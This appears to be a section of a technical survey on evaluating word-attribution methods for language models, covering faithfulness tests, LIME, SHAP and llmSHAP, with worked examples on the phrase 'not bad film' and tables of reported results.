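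| Method | π-Soft-NS, Llama 8B | π-Soft-NS, Mistral 7B | π-Soft-NS, Llama 70B | π-Soft-NC, Llama 8B | π-Soft-NC, Mistral 7B | π-Soft-NC, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (last layer) | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.603 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.370 |
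| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.593 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | not tested | 0.761 | 0.502 | not tested |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |

No method led on the sufficiency version. The methods' ranking changed from model to model and the gaps were small, although every method beat random scores on average. On the comprehensiveness version, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on all three models, while several established methods did no better than random scores. These included attention and Value Zeroing on the smaller Llama and Integrated Gradients on the larger one.

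Even apart from the tuning, Grad-ELLM's lead is weaker than it looks. On the smaller Llama, it leads on average only because of its score of 2.40 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Over the other four data sets, Value Zeroing and attention score slightly higher, at 0.57 against 0.55. Grad-ELLM also lost its lead when Huang and Chan held the smaller Llama's attention weights at their original values during the perturbation. Value Zeroing then ranked first, and Grad-ELLM fell below raw attention.

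Most of the advantage over random scores appeared at targets above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed more context to do the task or whether the methods ranked the top words in the wrong order. They did not test LIME, SHAP or attention rollout.

### Explaining classifiers that have learned nothing

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases that come from the explanation methods themselves. They generated texts of 20 tokens, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random, so that no token or position carried information about the label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times each, with different random seeds, on 8,000 such texts for each of three data sets. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance.

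For each test text, the researchers recorded which token got the highest score. Without a bias, these top tokens should have been spread evenly over positions and token types. The figures below are distances from an even spread, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (the maximum), averaged over the three data sets.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
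|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With ModernBERT on the full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text, while Integrated Gradients favoured full stops over commas. With BERT, the methods mostly favoured the end of the text. The trained models may explain some of these preferences, but they cannot explain the large differences between methods applied to the same model.

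Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the bias. On texts made of distinct punctuation marks, every method had a comprehensiveness of 0.00 or 0.01 and a sufficiency loss between −0.07 and 0.00. These scores are correct, since no token mattered to the models' predictions, but they do not distinguish the most biased method from the rest. Kamp and colleagues suggest using such near-zero results to check that a model has not picked up an accidental cue.

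The study's main measure has a weakness: it kept only the top token and ignored the size of its score. A method that scored all 20 tokens close to zero would have been nearly right, but tiny, consistent differences between those scores could have made it look heavily biased. A second experiment supports the finding. The researchers trained the same models to recognise statements about causes in three-sentence texts, using all six orders of each set of sentences. The models became almost perfect at this, yet explanations of BERT were still slightly biased towards the last sentence.

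### Agreement with words that people marked

Many data sets come with human rationales, the words or passages that annotators marked as evidence for the right answer. ERASER includes several ways to compare an explanation with these rationales. One counts an extracted passage as a match if the tokens it shares with a marked passage make up more than half of the two passages' combined tokens, counting shared tokens once. Another computes an F1 score over individual tokens.

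These are measures of plausibility, since the model may not have used the words that people marked. Suppose a classifier labels "not bad film" positive only because it has learned that three-word reviews tend to be positive. A person would mark "not bad", and an explanation that highlighted those words would get a perfect score even though the classifier hadn't used them. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a method has to explain wrong answers as well as right ones, and the evidence marked for the right answer is a poor guide to why a model gave the wrong one. The marks are often incomplete, too. DeYoung and colleagues had to collect fuller annotations for some data sets because the original annotators had marked only enough evidence to justify the label.

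The explanation method that does best on faithfulness may not do best on plausibility. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, compared eight methods on film reviews classified by XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness and SHAP on plausibility.

### Why deletion tests favour methods built on deletion

Leave-one-out scores each word by the effect of deleting it, so no method can do better on tests of whether deleting the top word changes the label, or whether the scores rank words by the effect of deleting each one. Zhou and Shah (2022) state this as a theorem in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. Huang and Chan note that Value Zeroing should likewise be the upper limit in a deletion test that measures the change in probability. Another common test, whether the scores add up to the total change in output, is circular in the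 same way, because methods designed to have this property pass automatically (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

Zhou and Shah took the idea to its conclusion. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, one might as well search for the ranking that maximises them. They did so for a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using the averages over all numbers of removed words:

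| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

They recommend the search as an explanation method in its own right and report that it also did well on other measures and in tests with a known right answer. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar idea to images by optimising the insertion and deletion curves directly.

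In the toy example, "not bad film", deleting the words in the order "not", "film", "bad" gives the smallest possible area under the deletion curve, 0.375. Deleting "film" second leaves "bad" in place for another step, which holds the probability at 0.10. A search that minimised this area would therefore rank "film", which has no effect, above "bad", which has a strong effect. Adding sufficiency to the target, as Zhou and Shah do, only ties that order with "not", "bad", "film".

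The way a test removes units can also determine which explanation method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Back to the Baseline* for a linear model, whose output is a sum of inputs $x_i$ multiplied by weights $w_i$. Setting an input to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best explanation ranks inputs by that product, which Input × Gradient computes. Adding random noise of the same typical size to each input changes the output in proportion to $w_i$ alone, so the plain gradient scores best. In their experiments on an image classifier, the ranking of more than 15 methods on the deletion test varied widely with what replaced the removed units. Insertion curves gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the insertion score came from heavily damaged images.

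Deletion tests are still useful for someone who wants to know how an answer would change if a passage were missing, and a method that computes this directly deserves to score best. The circularity matters when people take the result as evidence about the model's reasoning in general.

### Making the test more independent

One remedy is to replace the top-ranked tokens with other plausible tokens instead of deleting them, a test that has been important for attention rollout. This gives methods built on deletion less of an advantage, but it would favor a method that uses the same replacements. Running several removal schemes is therefore better than switching to a new one. If a method ranks first under deletion, fluent replacement and blocked attention, the choice of scheme is unlikely to be the reason.

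In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") for image classifiers. According to Picard and colleagues, they were concerned that removing parts of an input makes it unfamiliar to the model. ROAR removes the top-ranked parts from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. The damaged inputs are familiar to the new model, but it is a different model and may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. ROAR is also prohibitively expensive for large language models, since comparing five methods at five levels of removal takes 25 training runs.

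One way to test an explanation is to plant a cue that the model is known to use and see whether the explanation identifies it. For example, a developer can add a meaningless word to half the training reviews, label all of those positive, and confirm that adding the word to a new review flips the model's answer. A faithful explanation of a flipped answer must then rank that word at or near the top. Someone who cannot train the model can instead put an arbitrary rule in the prompt, such as "answer positive if the review mentions a Tuesday", and check that the model obeys it before testing the explanation. The experiment by Kamp and colleagues covers the opposite case, in which there is nothing to find. Failure to identify a planted cue is a good reason to drop a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail on ordinary text, where the evidence is spread over many words.

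### A short testing procedure

1. Before running any method, write down the units, the output to measure, the numbers of units to remove, the inputs to test and the measure that will decide the result. Choose at least two ways of removing text, including one that the explanation method does not use itself.
2. Run each original input several times, and do the same with all the scored text removed. The first set of runs shows how much the output varies by chance, and the second how far removal can move it. Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend measuring how much trivial edits, such as deleting a comma, change the answer.
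3. Compute comprehensiveness and the sufficiency loss at several numbers of units. If the sizes of the scores matter, and not only their order, compute $R^2$ on new masks as well.
4. Do the same for many random rankings of the same units. In "not bad film", a randomly chosen top word has an average comprehensiveness of 0.37 and an average sufficiency loss of 0.47. Ranking "not" first is thus clearly better than chance on comprehensiveness and only slightly better on sufficiency. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by its random counterpart, so that anything above 1 beats chance.
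5. Include leave-one-out as a second baseline. If an expensive method cannot beat it under a removal scheme other than deletion, there is little reason to pay for the expensive one.
6. Repeat the explanation itself with new random seeds, and repeat the model calls if the model samples its answers. Report the spread along with the average, and name a winner only if its lead is larger than that spread under every removal scheme.

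## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

Leave-one-out never examines what happens when two words go missing together. LIME does, because it removes random groups of words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. For text it works like this:

1. Draw a number at random, remove that many randomly chosen words, and repeat this thousands of times.
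2. Run the model on each shortened text and record the value, usually the probability of the label.
3. Give each result a weight, larger when the shortened text is closer to the original.
4. Fit a surrogate, a weighted sum over a limited number of words, to the recorded values.
5. Use each word's coefficient in the surrogate as its score.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) points out that the standard LIME software treats each distinct word as one unit and removes all its copies together. The two uses of "not" in "not bad, not good" therefore share one score, even if they affect the model differently.

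### The loss

The surrogate is the function $g(z) = A_0 + \sum_i A_i z_i$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z \in Z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(v(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $Z$ is the set of sampled masks, $v(z)$ is the model's value for mask $z$, and $\pi(z)$ is the mask's weight. The squared difference is the surrogate's error on that mask. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, limits the length of the explanation. It is zero if at most $K$ words have a nonzero coefficient and infinite otherwise. Finding the best $K$ words exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the chosen words by weighted least squares.

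The weight depends only on the share of words removed. In the standard software, a text that has lost $k$ of its $d$ distinct words gets

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - k/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. A text with half its words missing still has a weight of 0.50, and one with 90% missing has 0.02. Since every number of removals is equally likely, a typical sample lacks about half the words. LIME's "local" neighbourhood thus contains a lot of badly damaged text, with all the problems that this causes for a language model.

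### LIME scores for "not bad film"

This example uses the probabilities for "not bad film" from the earlier table. A three-word phrase has only eight masks, so sampling is unnecessary. With the default width, the weights for one, two and three removed words would be about 0.76, 0.24 and 0.0003. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, the example instead uses 1/2, 1/4 and 0, with a weight of 1 for the full phrase.

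Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each of the four coefficients gives four linear equations. Their solution is

$$g(z) = 0.02 + 0.49\,z_{\text{not}} + 0.19\,z_{\text{bad}} + 0.05\,z_{\text{film}}.$$

| Words kept | Weight | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad film | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| not bad | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| not film | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| bad film | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
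| not | 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| bad | 1/4 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| film | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

LIME ranks the words in a sensible order, but it gives "film" a score of 0.05 even though adding or deleting "film" never changes the model's output. This happens because "not" and "bad" have a joint effect that no weighted sum can represent. Without that effect, the surrogate could match every value exactly and "film" would get zero. Because an exact match is impossible, LIME picks the coefficients that make the errors smallest overall. Among the samples with any weight, the largest error is on the one containing only "film", where the surrogate predicts 0.07 and the model gives 0.50. A positive coefficient for "film" reduces that error.

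The score of "film" also depends on the weights. The surrogate makes a similar error on the empty text, but that text has no weight here. A higher constant would reduce this error without a contribution from "film", and giving the empty text a weight of 1/8 would bring the score of "film" back to exactly zero. The effect is usually small in longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, for a model that responds only when certain words occur together, the scores of all other words shrink roughly in proportion to $1/d$ when the kernel is wide.

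Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits its samples and showing the result to the user. In the example, the weighted $R^2$ is 0.67, which suggests that the three scores leave out much of the model's behaviour.

### What the user sets

Kernel width has the least obvious effect. For "not bad film" it changes the scores like this:

| Kernel | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
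| Very narrow | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Very wide (all eight masks equal) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

A very narrow kernel reproduces the leave-one-out scores. With a very wide one, "bad" appears not to matter. Adding "bad" raises the probability by 0.40 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.40 when "not" is absent, and the kernel width determines how LIME weights these two effects. None of the three rows is wrong, but they measure different things, and a reader can't tell from the scores alone what was measured.

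Changing the width can even reverse a score's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The practical course is to run LIME at several widths and discount any word whose score changes sign.

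The number of samples mainly affects random error. The default is 5,000, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their experiments. Sampling was quick with the small classifiers of 2016. Using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction of a random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. With a language model behind a commercial API, the same explanation requires 5,000 paid calls.

Lowering $K$, the limit on the number of words, shortens the list and also changes the remaining scores, because LIME refits the simple model using only the words that remain. Limiting the example to two words drops "film" and moves the other scores slightly, to 0.48 and 0.18. A low limit hides cases where many words each contribute a little, while a high one fills the list with scores that may be artefacts of the fit, like the one for "film".

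### Different seeds, different scores

Two runs of LIME on the same text and model can disagree because each draws its own masks. Suppose a run on "not bad film" misses the mask that keeps only "film" but draws all the others. The word scores become 0.70, 0.40 and 0, and the surrogate fits the weighted samples perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. The missing sample has doubled the score for "bad", but this can't be seen from the $R^2$. The surrogate therefore needs testing on masks it was not fitted to.

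*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, measures this instability by running LIME $R$ times and averaging the rank correlation $\rho$ over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{a<b} \rho\bigl(A^{(a)}, A^{(b)}\bigr).$$

If two runs rank the words "not", "bad", "film" and a third ranks them "not", "film", "bad", the three pairwise correlations are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and their average, the consistency, is 0.67. On a long text, this average depends heavily on the order of the many words with scores near zero, words that hardly anyone reads, so it makes sense to check separately whether the top few words stay the same.

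Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on BERT and two related encoders. They compared explanations made with 1,000 to 7,000 samples against one made with the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% and 82% on two data sets but 71.5% on IMDb film reviews, which suggests that longer texts need more samples. On IMDb, small changes in the sample count made a large difference when the count was below about 4,000. Because the comparison varied both the sample count and the random masks, it does not show how much two runs with 5,000 samples each would differ.

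Burger and colleagues also built XAIFooler, an algorithm that replaces unimportant words with near-synonyms to disturb the explanation. In a patient's description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh place in the explanation, while the predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers. LIME may not be the only cause, since the classifier may also use the reworded text differently. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) note in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, that users can't tell which part of the process makes an explanation unstable.

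Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but a different seed would still give different scores. Averaging the scores over several seeds reduces the random error. Ten runs cut it to about a third but need ten times as many model calls. Other remedies change the sampling itself. *Green LIME* (2025) applies the statistical theory of experimental design to choose samples for the information they provide. DLIME replaces random perturbation with clustering, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that it has better stability and local fidelity. Zafar and Khan designed DLIME for computer-aided diagnosis, not text. For a text with ten units or fewer, a simpler deterministic method is to run all the masks, of which there are at most 1,024.

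These remedies don't make a stable score faithful. The calculation for "not bad film" used every mask, so it would give the same scores each time, including 0.05 for "film".

### Tests on models with known answers

The best evidence for LIME comes from tests on simple models whose workings are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, then checked how many of those words LIME found. LIME found more than 90% on average for both kinds of model. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

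Mardaoui and Garreau used LIME to explain a rule that returned 1 if a restaurant review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave those three words high scores and the rest scores near zero. Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that LIME's scores converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their proof requires an impractically large number of samples, because the number includes a factor of $e^{10/\nu^2}$, about $10^{69}$ at the default width. But their runs with 5,000 samples came close to the predicted values.

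LIME has also exposed faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues examined one that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects.

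All these models treat a text as an unordered collection of words, so deleting some of them leaves a normal input. Language models are sensitive to word order and grammar, so LIME's success on bag-of-words models is weak evidence that it will explain language models equally well.

### LLiMe and LIME-LLM

Two recent variants use a language model to write fluent neighbours of the original text. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) lets the new texts use words that the original did not contain and makes sure they cover all the classes. Mihaila and colleagues object that a free paraphrase changes grammar, tone and vocabulary at once, so the surrogate can't isolate which change affected the output.

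LIME-LLM, published in January 2026, first chooses which words to mask. A language model then fills the gaps and must leave the other words unchanged. For each explanation it writes 20 texts, half with fillings meant to preserve the label and half with fillings meant to change it. The classifier then runs on those 20 texts instead of 5,000. For a sentence of 20 words or more, the regression has more coefficients than samples, so the data alone cannot determine the coefficients and the fit depends on the penalty $\Omega$.

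Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 items that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 each from SST-2 (sentiment), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). They compared its word scores with a set of words marked by people, using ROC-AUC. This measure is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores get 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
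|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Agreement with human-marked words measures plausibility, though Mihaila and colleagues describe this as an improvement in fidelity. The design also gives LIME-LLM an advantage on this test, because it preferentially masks words that look important beforehand, such as strong sentiment words, and fills the gaps using a language model that can predict well which words matter to people. Some of the agreement with human readers may therefore come from the language model and not from BERT.

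LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA, well below the 0.5 or so expected from a method with no signal. Mihaila and colleagues explain the score by saying that deleting words from an ungrammatical sentence provides no signal, but that wouldn't account for a score this low. Reversing LIME's ranking would have scored 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. Something systematic must have pushed the marked words down the ranking, possibly the treatment of positive and negative scores. The kernel width may also have contributed. Mihaila and colleagues report a default of 0.75, whereas Mardaoui and Garreau give 0.25 for the text software, or 25 on the scale used in its code.

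The lead over Integrated Gradients is also fragile. On SST-2 it is 0.016, measured on 50 sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts for the main results. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, LIME-LLM's score fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below Integrated Gradients on both. The experiment shows that 20 controlled texts can produce explanations that people find sensible, but whether those explanations are more faithful than LIME's remains untested.

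### LIME on larger models

In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) used LIME to explain predictions by four sizes of the encoder DeBERTaV3, from 22 million to 304 million parameters. They used 100 examples from each of three data sets, MNLI, e-SNLI and CoS-e. In MNLI and e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. CoS-e consists of common-sense questions.

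| Measure | Data set | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | MNLI | 0.785 | 0.823 |
| Comprehensiveness | e-SNLI | 0.726 | 0.778 |
| Comprehensiveness | CoS-e | 0.304 | 0.391 |
| Overlap with human-marked words | e-SNLI | 0.282 | 0.256 |
| Overlap with human-marked words | CoS-e | 0.233 | 0.230 |

A more accurate model need not rely on the words that people mark, so the flat overlap doesn't support Heyen and colleagues' inference that LIME's explanations are somewhat out of line with what the larger models do. The rise in comprehensiveness is not strong evidence of better explanations either. Only the gain on CoS-e is large compared with the standard errors, and a larger model may start from a higher probability, which leaves more room for a drop. The largest of these models is also very small by current standards.

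In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) ran LIME at scale on two decoders, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote five explanations of each answer. The researchers used LIME, and separately a version of Integrated Gradients, to score how important each prompt token was to the answer and to each explanation. They then ranked the explanations by how well their scores matched the answer's.

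Across 10,880 questions, the two methods picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three choices overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two unrelated rankings of five items would agree just as much. At least one of the methods was therefore a poor guide to which explanation matched the answer. LIME is plausibly the poor guide, because it used only 500 samples per attribution, which Burger and colleagues consider too few, and replaced the removed tokens with padding, which is unlike ordinary text.

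LIME can also run on closed models that return only text. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies a variant called gSMILE to GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. gSMILE alters the prompt a few dozen times, measures how far the output shifts each time, and fits the surrogate to those shifts. The paper compares fidelity between models on a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", which is weak evidence for how they compare on other prompts. A few dozen samples may be enough for a six-word prompt but not for one of several hundred words, which is why ContextCite and MExGen fit their surrogates to larger units such as sentences.

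## SHAP: sharing the output among the inputs by Shapley values

LIME's scores for "not bad film" depend on the kernel width the user picks. SHAP instead starts from a few properties that a fair division of the output should have. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, are the only scores that have all of them.

For a set $N$ of $n$ units, the Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

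$S$ is a set of other units, and the bracket is the change in value when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the units of $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change in value from adding $i$ when the units are added in a random order.

### Shapley values for "not bad film"

Three words can be added in six orders. The order of addition determines only which words are present at each step, and the text always keeps its original word order.

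| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" | Change from "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.30, which is the rise from 0.50 for the empty text to 0.80 for the full phrase. Leave-one-out counted the joint effect of "not" and "bad" (0.80) twice, but Shapley values split it equally, so "not" gets −0.10 + 0.40 = 0.30 and "bad" gets −0.40 + 0.40 = 0.

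"Bad" scores zero because adding it lowers the probability when "not" is absent and raises it by the same amount when "not" is already present. A reader who sees only the scores might conclude that the model ignores the word, even though deleting it would halve the probability. Interaction methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid this by giving pairs of words separate scores.

The exact zero also depends on measuring the output as a probability. With log probabilities, "not" scores 0.93 and "bad" scores −0.46. Both sets of scores are correct Shapley values, but for different value functions.

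### The four properties

Efficiency means the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the value of the full input and the value with every unit removed. The second term is seldom zero for a language model, because the model produces output even for an empty prompt. Symmetry means two units get the same score if they have the same effect whichever other units are present. The null player property means a unit that never changes the value gets a score of zero, so "film" gets zero here, whereas LIME gave it 0.05.

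Linearity means that when two value functions are added, each unit's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the two functions. For example, if the value is the average log probability of the tokens in an answer, a word's score for the answer is the average of its scores for the individual tokens.

Only Shapley values have all four properties, but that doesn't make them right for every question about a model, because a user may not need scores that add up.

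### What Lundberg and Lee added

Other researchers had already used Shapley values to explain predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all describe an output with the same kind of surrogate, a constant plus a score for each unit present. Within this family, they showed, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

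- The surrogate matches the model exactly on the full input.
- A unit that is missing from the original input gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a unit's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, its score does not fall.

LIME with its usual settings fails at least one of these. In the earlier example, its surrogate predicted 0.75 for "not bad film", but the model gave 0.80.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in simple invented cases. In one, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives each symptom a credit of 1, which was also the most common answer among 30 people. This is weak support for SHAP in particular, because any method that treats the two symptoms alike and makes the credits add up to 2 gives the same answer.

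Lundberg and Lee define the value of a set of words as the model's expected output given those words, which requires averaging over all the texts that could plausibly surround them. Most users run something less demanding. Lundberg and Lee themselves simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, and fill the gaps without regard to the remaining words. That assumption is plainly false for text, and it brings back the problem of unnatural inputs. But with plausible fillings, a word that the model never uses can get credit because its presence makes an influential word more likely to appear in the gap.

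### Three ways to estimate the scores

Calculating Shapley values exactly for $n$ units requires evaluating all $2^n$ masks, about a billion for 30 units, so anyone scoring the individual words in a paragraph has to estimate the values.

Permutation sampling draws random orders, adds the units one by one in each order and averages the changes. Each order takes $n-1$ new model calls once the user has run the full and the empty text. The changes within an order always add up to the total, so efficiency holds as long as the user runs each mask only once. However, the estimates for individual units are less precise. In the example, one order gives "not" either −0.10 or 0.70, and the average over 100 orders still has a standard error of 0.04. Following each order with its reverse reduces the error considerably, because the reversal cancels the error from any joint effect of two words. The values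 for "not" from "not, bad, film" and "film, bad, not" average to exactly 0.30.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets Shapley values from the same kind of regression as LIME. It drops LIME's limit on the number of words and gives a mask that keeps $k$ of the $n$ units the weight

$$\pi = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, so in practice the surrogate has to match the model on both. With 10 units, a mask that keeps one or nine units gets a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five gets about 0.0014. LIME, by contrast, gives almost no weight to a text with only one word left.

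KernelSHAP uses every model call to estimate all the scores together. In tests on two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that it reached similar accuracy with fewer calls than sampling each feature separately. When it uses only a sample of the masks, its scores still add up to the right total, but they vary from run to run.

Matching the model's output on the full text and on the text with every word removed can make the surrogate less accurate when only some words are removed. For "not bad film", the surrogate becomes $0.50 + 0.30\,z_{\text{not}}$, which has an $R^2$ of −0.28 over the eight masks, while the best weighted sum reached 0.36 with the same word scores and a lower constant. Shapley values explain the difference between the model's outputs with all the words and with none, and they do not reliably predict its output when half the words are missing.

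Partition SHAP needs fewer model calls because it arranges the words in a tree of nested groups of neighbours. It divides the output among the largest groups first, then divides each group's share among its parts, until it reaches single words. In effect, it averages only over orders in which the members of a group are added one after another. With a balanced tree, the number of calls for an exact result grows roughly with the square of the number of words instead of doubling with every word.

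A drawback of Partition SHAP is that its scores depend on the grouping. Suppose a review contains "superb", "wonderful" and "moving", and any one of them raises the probability by 0.30, with the others adding nothing further. Their Shapley values are 0.10 each. If Partition SHAP groups the first two together, they get 0.075 each and "moving" gets 0.15, although all three words have the same effect on the probability. Grouping suits text where neighbouring words act as a phrase, as in "not bad", but is less suited to a prompt in which an instruction at the top changes the meaning of a passage far below.

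### llmSHAP and random answers

Shapley's properties assume that a given set of units always has the same value. A language model that samples its answers breaks this assumption. Naudot and colleagues worked out the consequences in llmSHAP (November 2025).

The calculation uses each mask's value several times. The value of "bad film", for example, counts negatively towards the score of "not" and positively towards the scores of "bad" and "film", and these entries cancel in the sum of the scores. If the user reruns the model for each use and gets 0.10 when scoring "not" but 0.16 when scoring the other two words, the entries no longer cancel, and the total is off by 0.02. Averaging several answers for each use reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Storing one value per mask and reusing it restores efficiency exactly.

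A small score from a cached calculation can still be noise, even though the scores add up exactly. The word "film", for instance, gets a score of zero only if the stored values with and without it are equal, and sampled answers often differ slightly.

To make fewer model calls, llmSHAP can also use a sliding window. It computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time while keeping all the others in the prompt, then averages each unit's scores over the windows that contain it. A window of one unit gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the input gives full Shapley values. Window sizes in between can violate both efficiency and symmetry, but a unit that never affects the output still gets a score of zero.

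Naudot and colleagues prove this with four features and a window of two. The value is 1 for the sets {a, b} and {b, c}, 2 for all four features and 0 for every other set, so features a and c play identical roles. Their proof treats features outside the window as absent, but their algorithm keeps them in the prompt, so the table gives both versions of the scores.

| Feature | Exact Shapley value | Window, others absent | Window, others kept |
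|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| c | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| d | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 2 | 5/4 | 13/4 |

Either way, a scores more than c and the total is not 2, because a is at the end of the list and appears in only one window, while c shares one of its windows with d.

With 10 features, a full Shapley calculation takes 10,240 model calls if the model is called afresh for every answer, and 1,024 if answers are cached and reused. Using a window of three features takes at most 64 calls, and leave-one-out takes 11.

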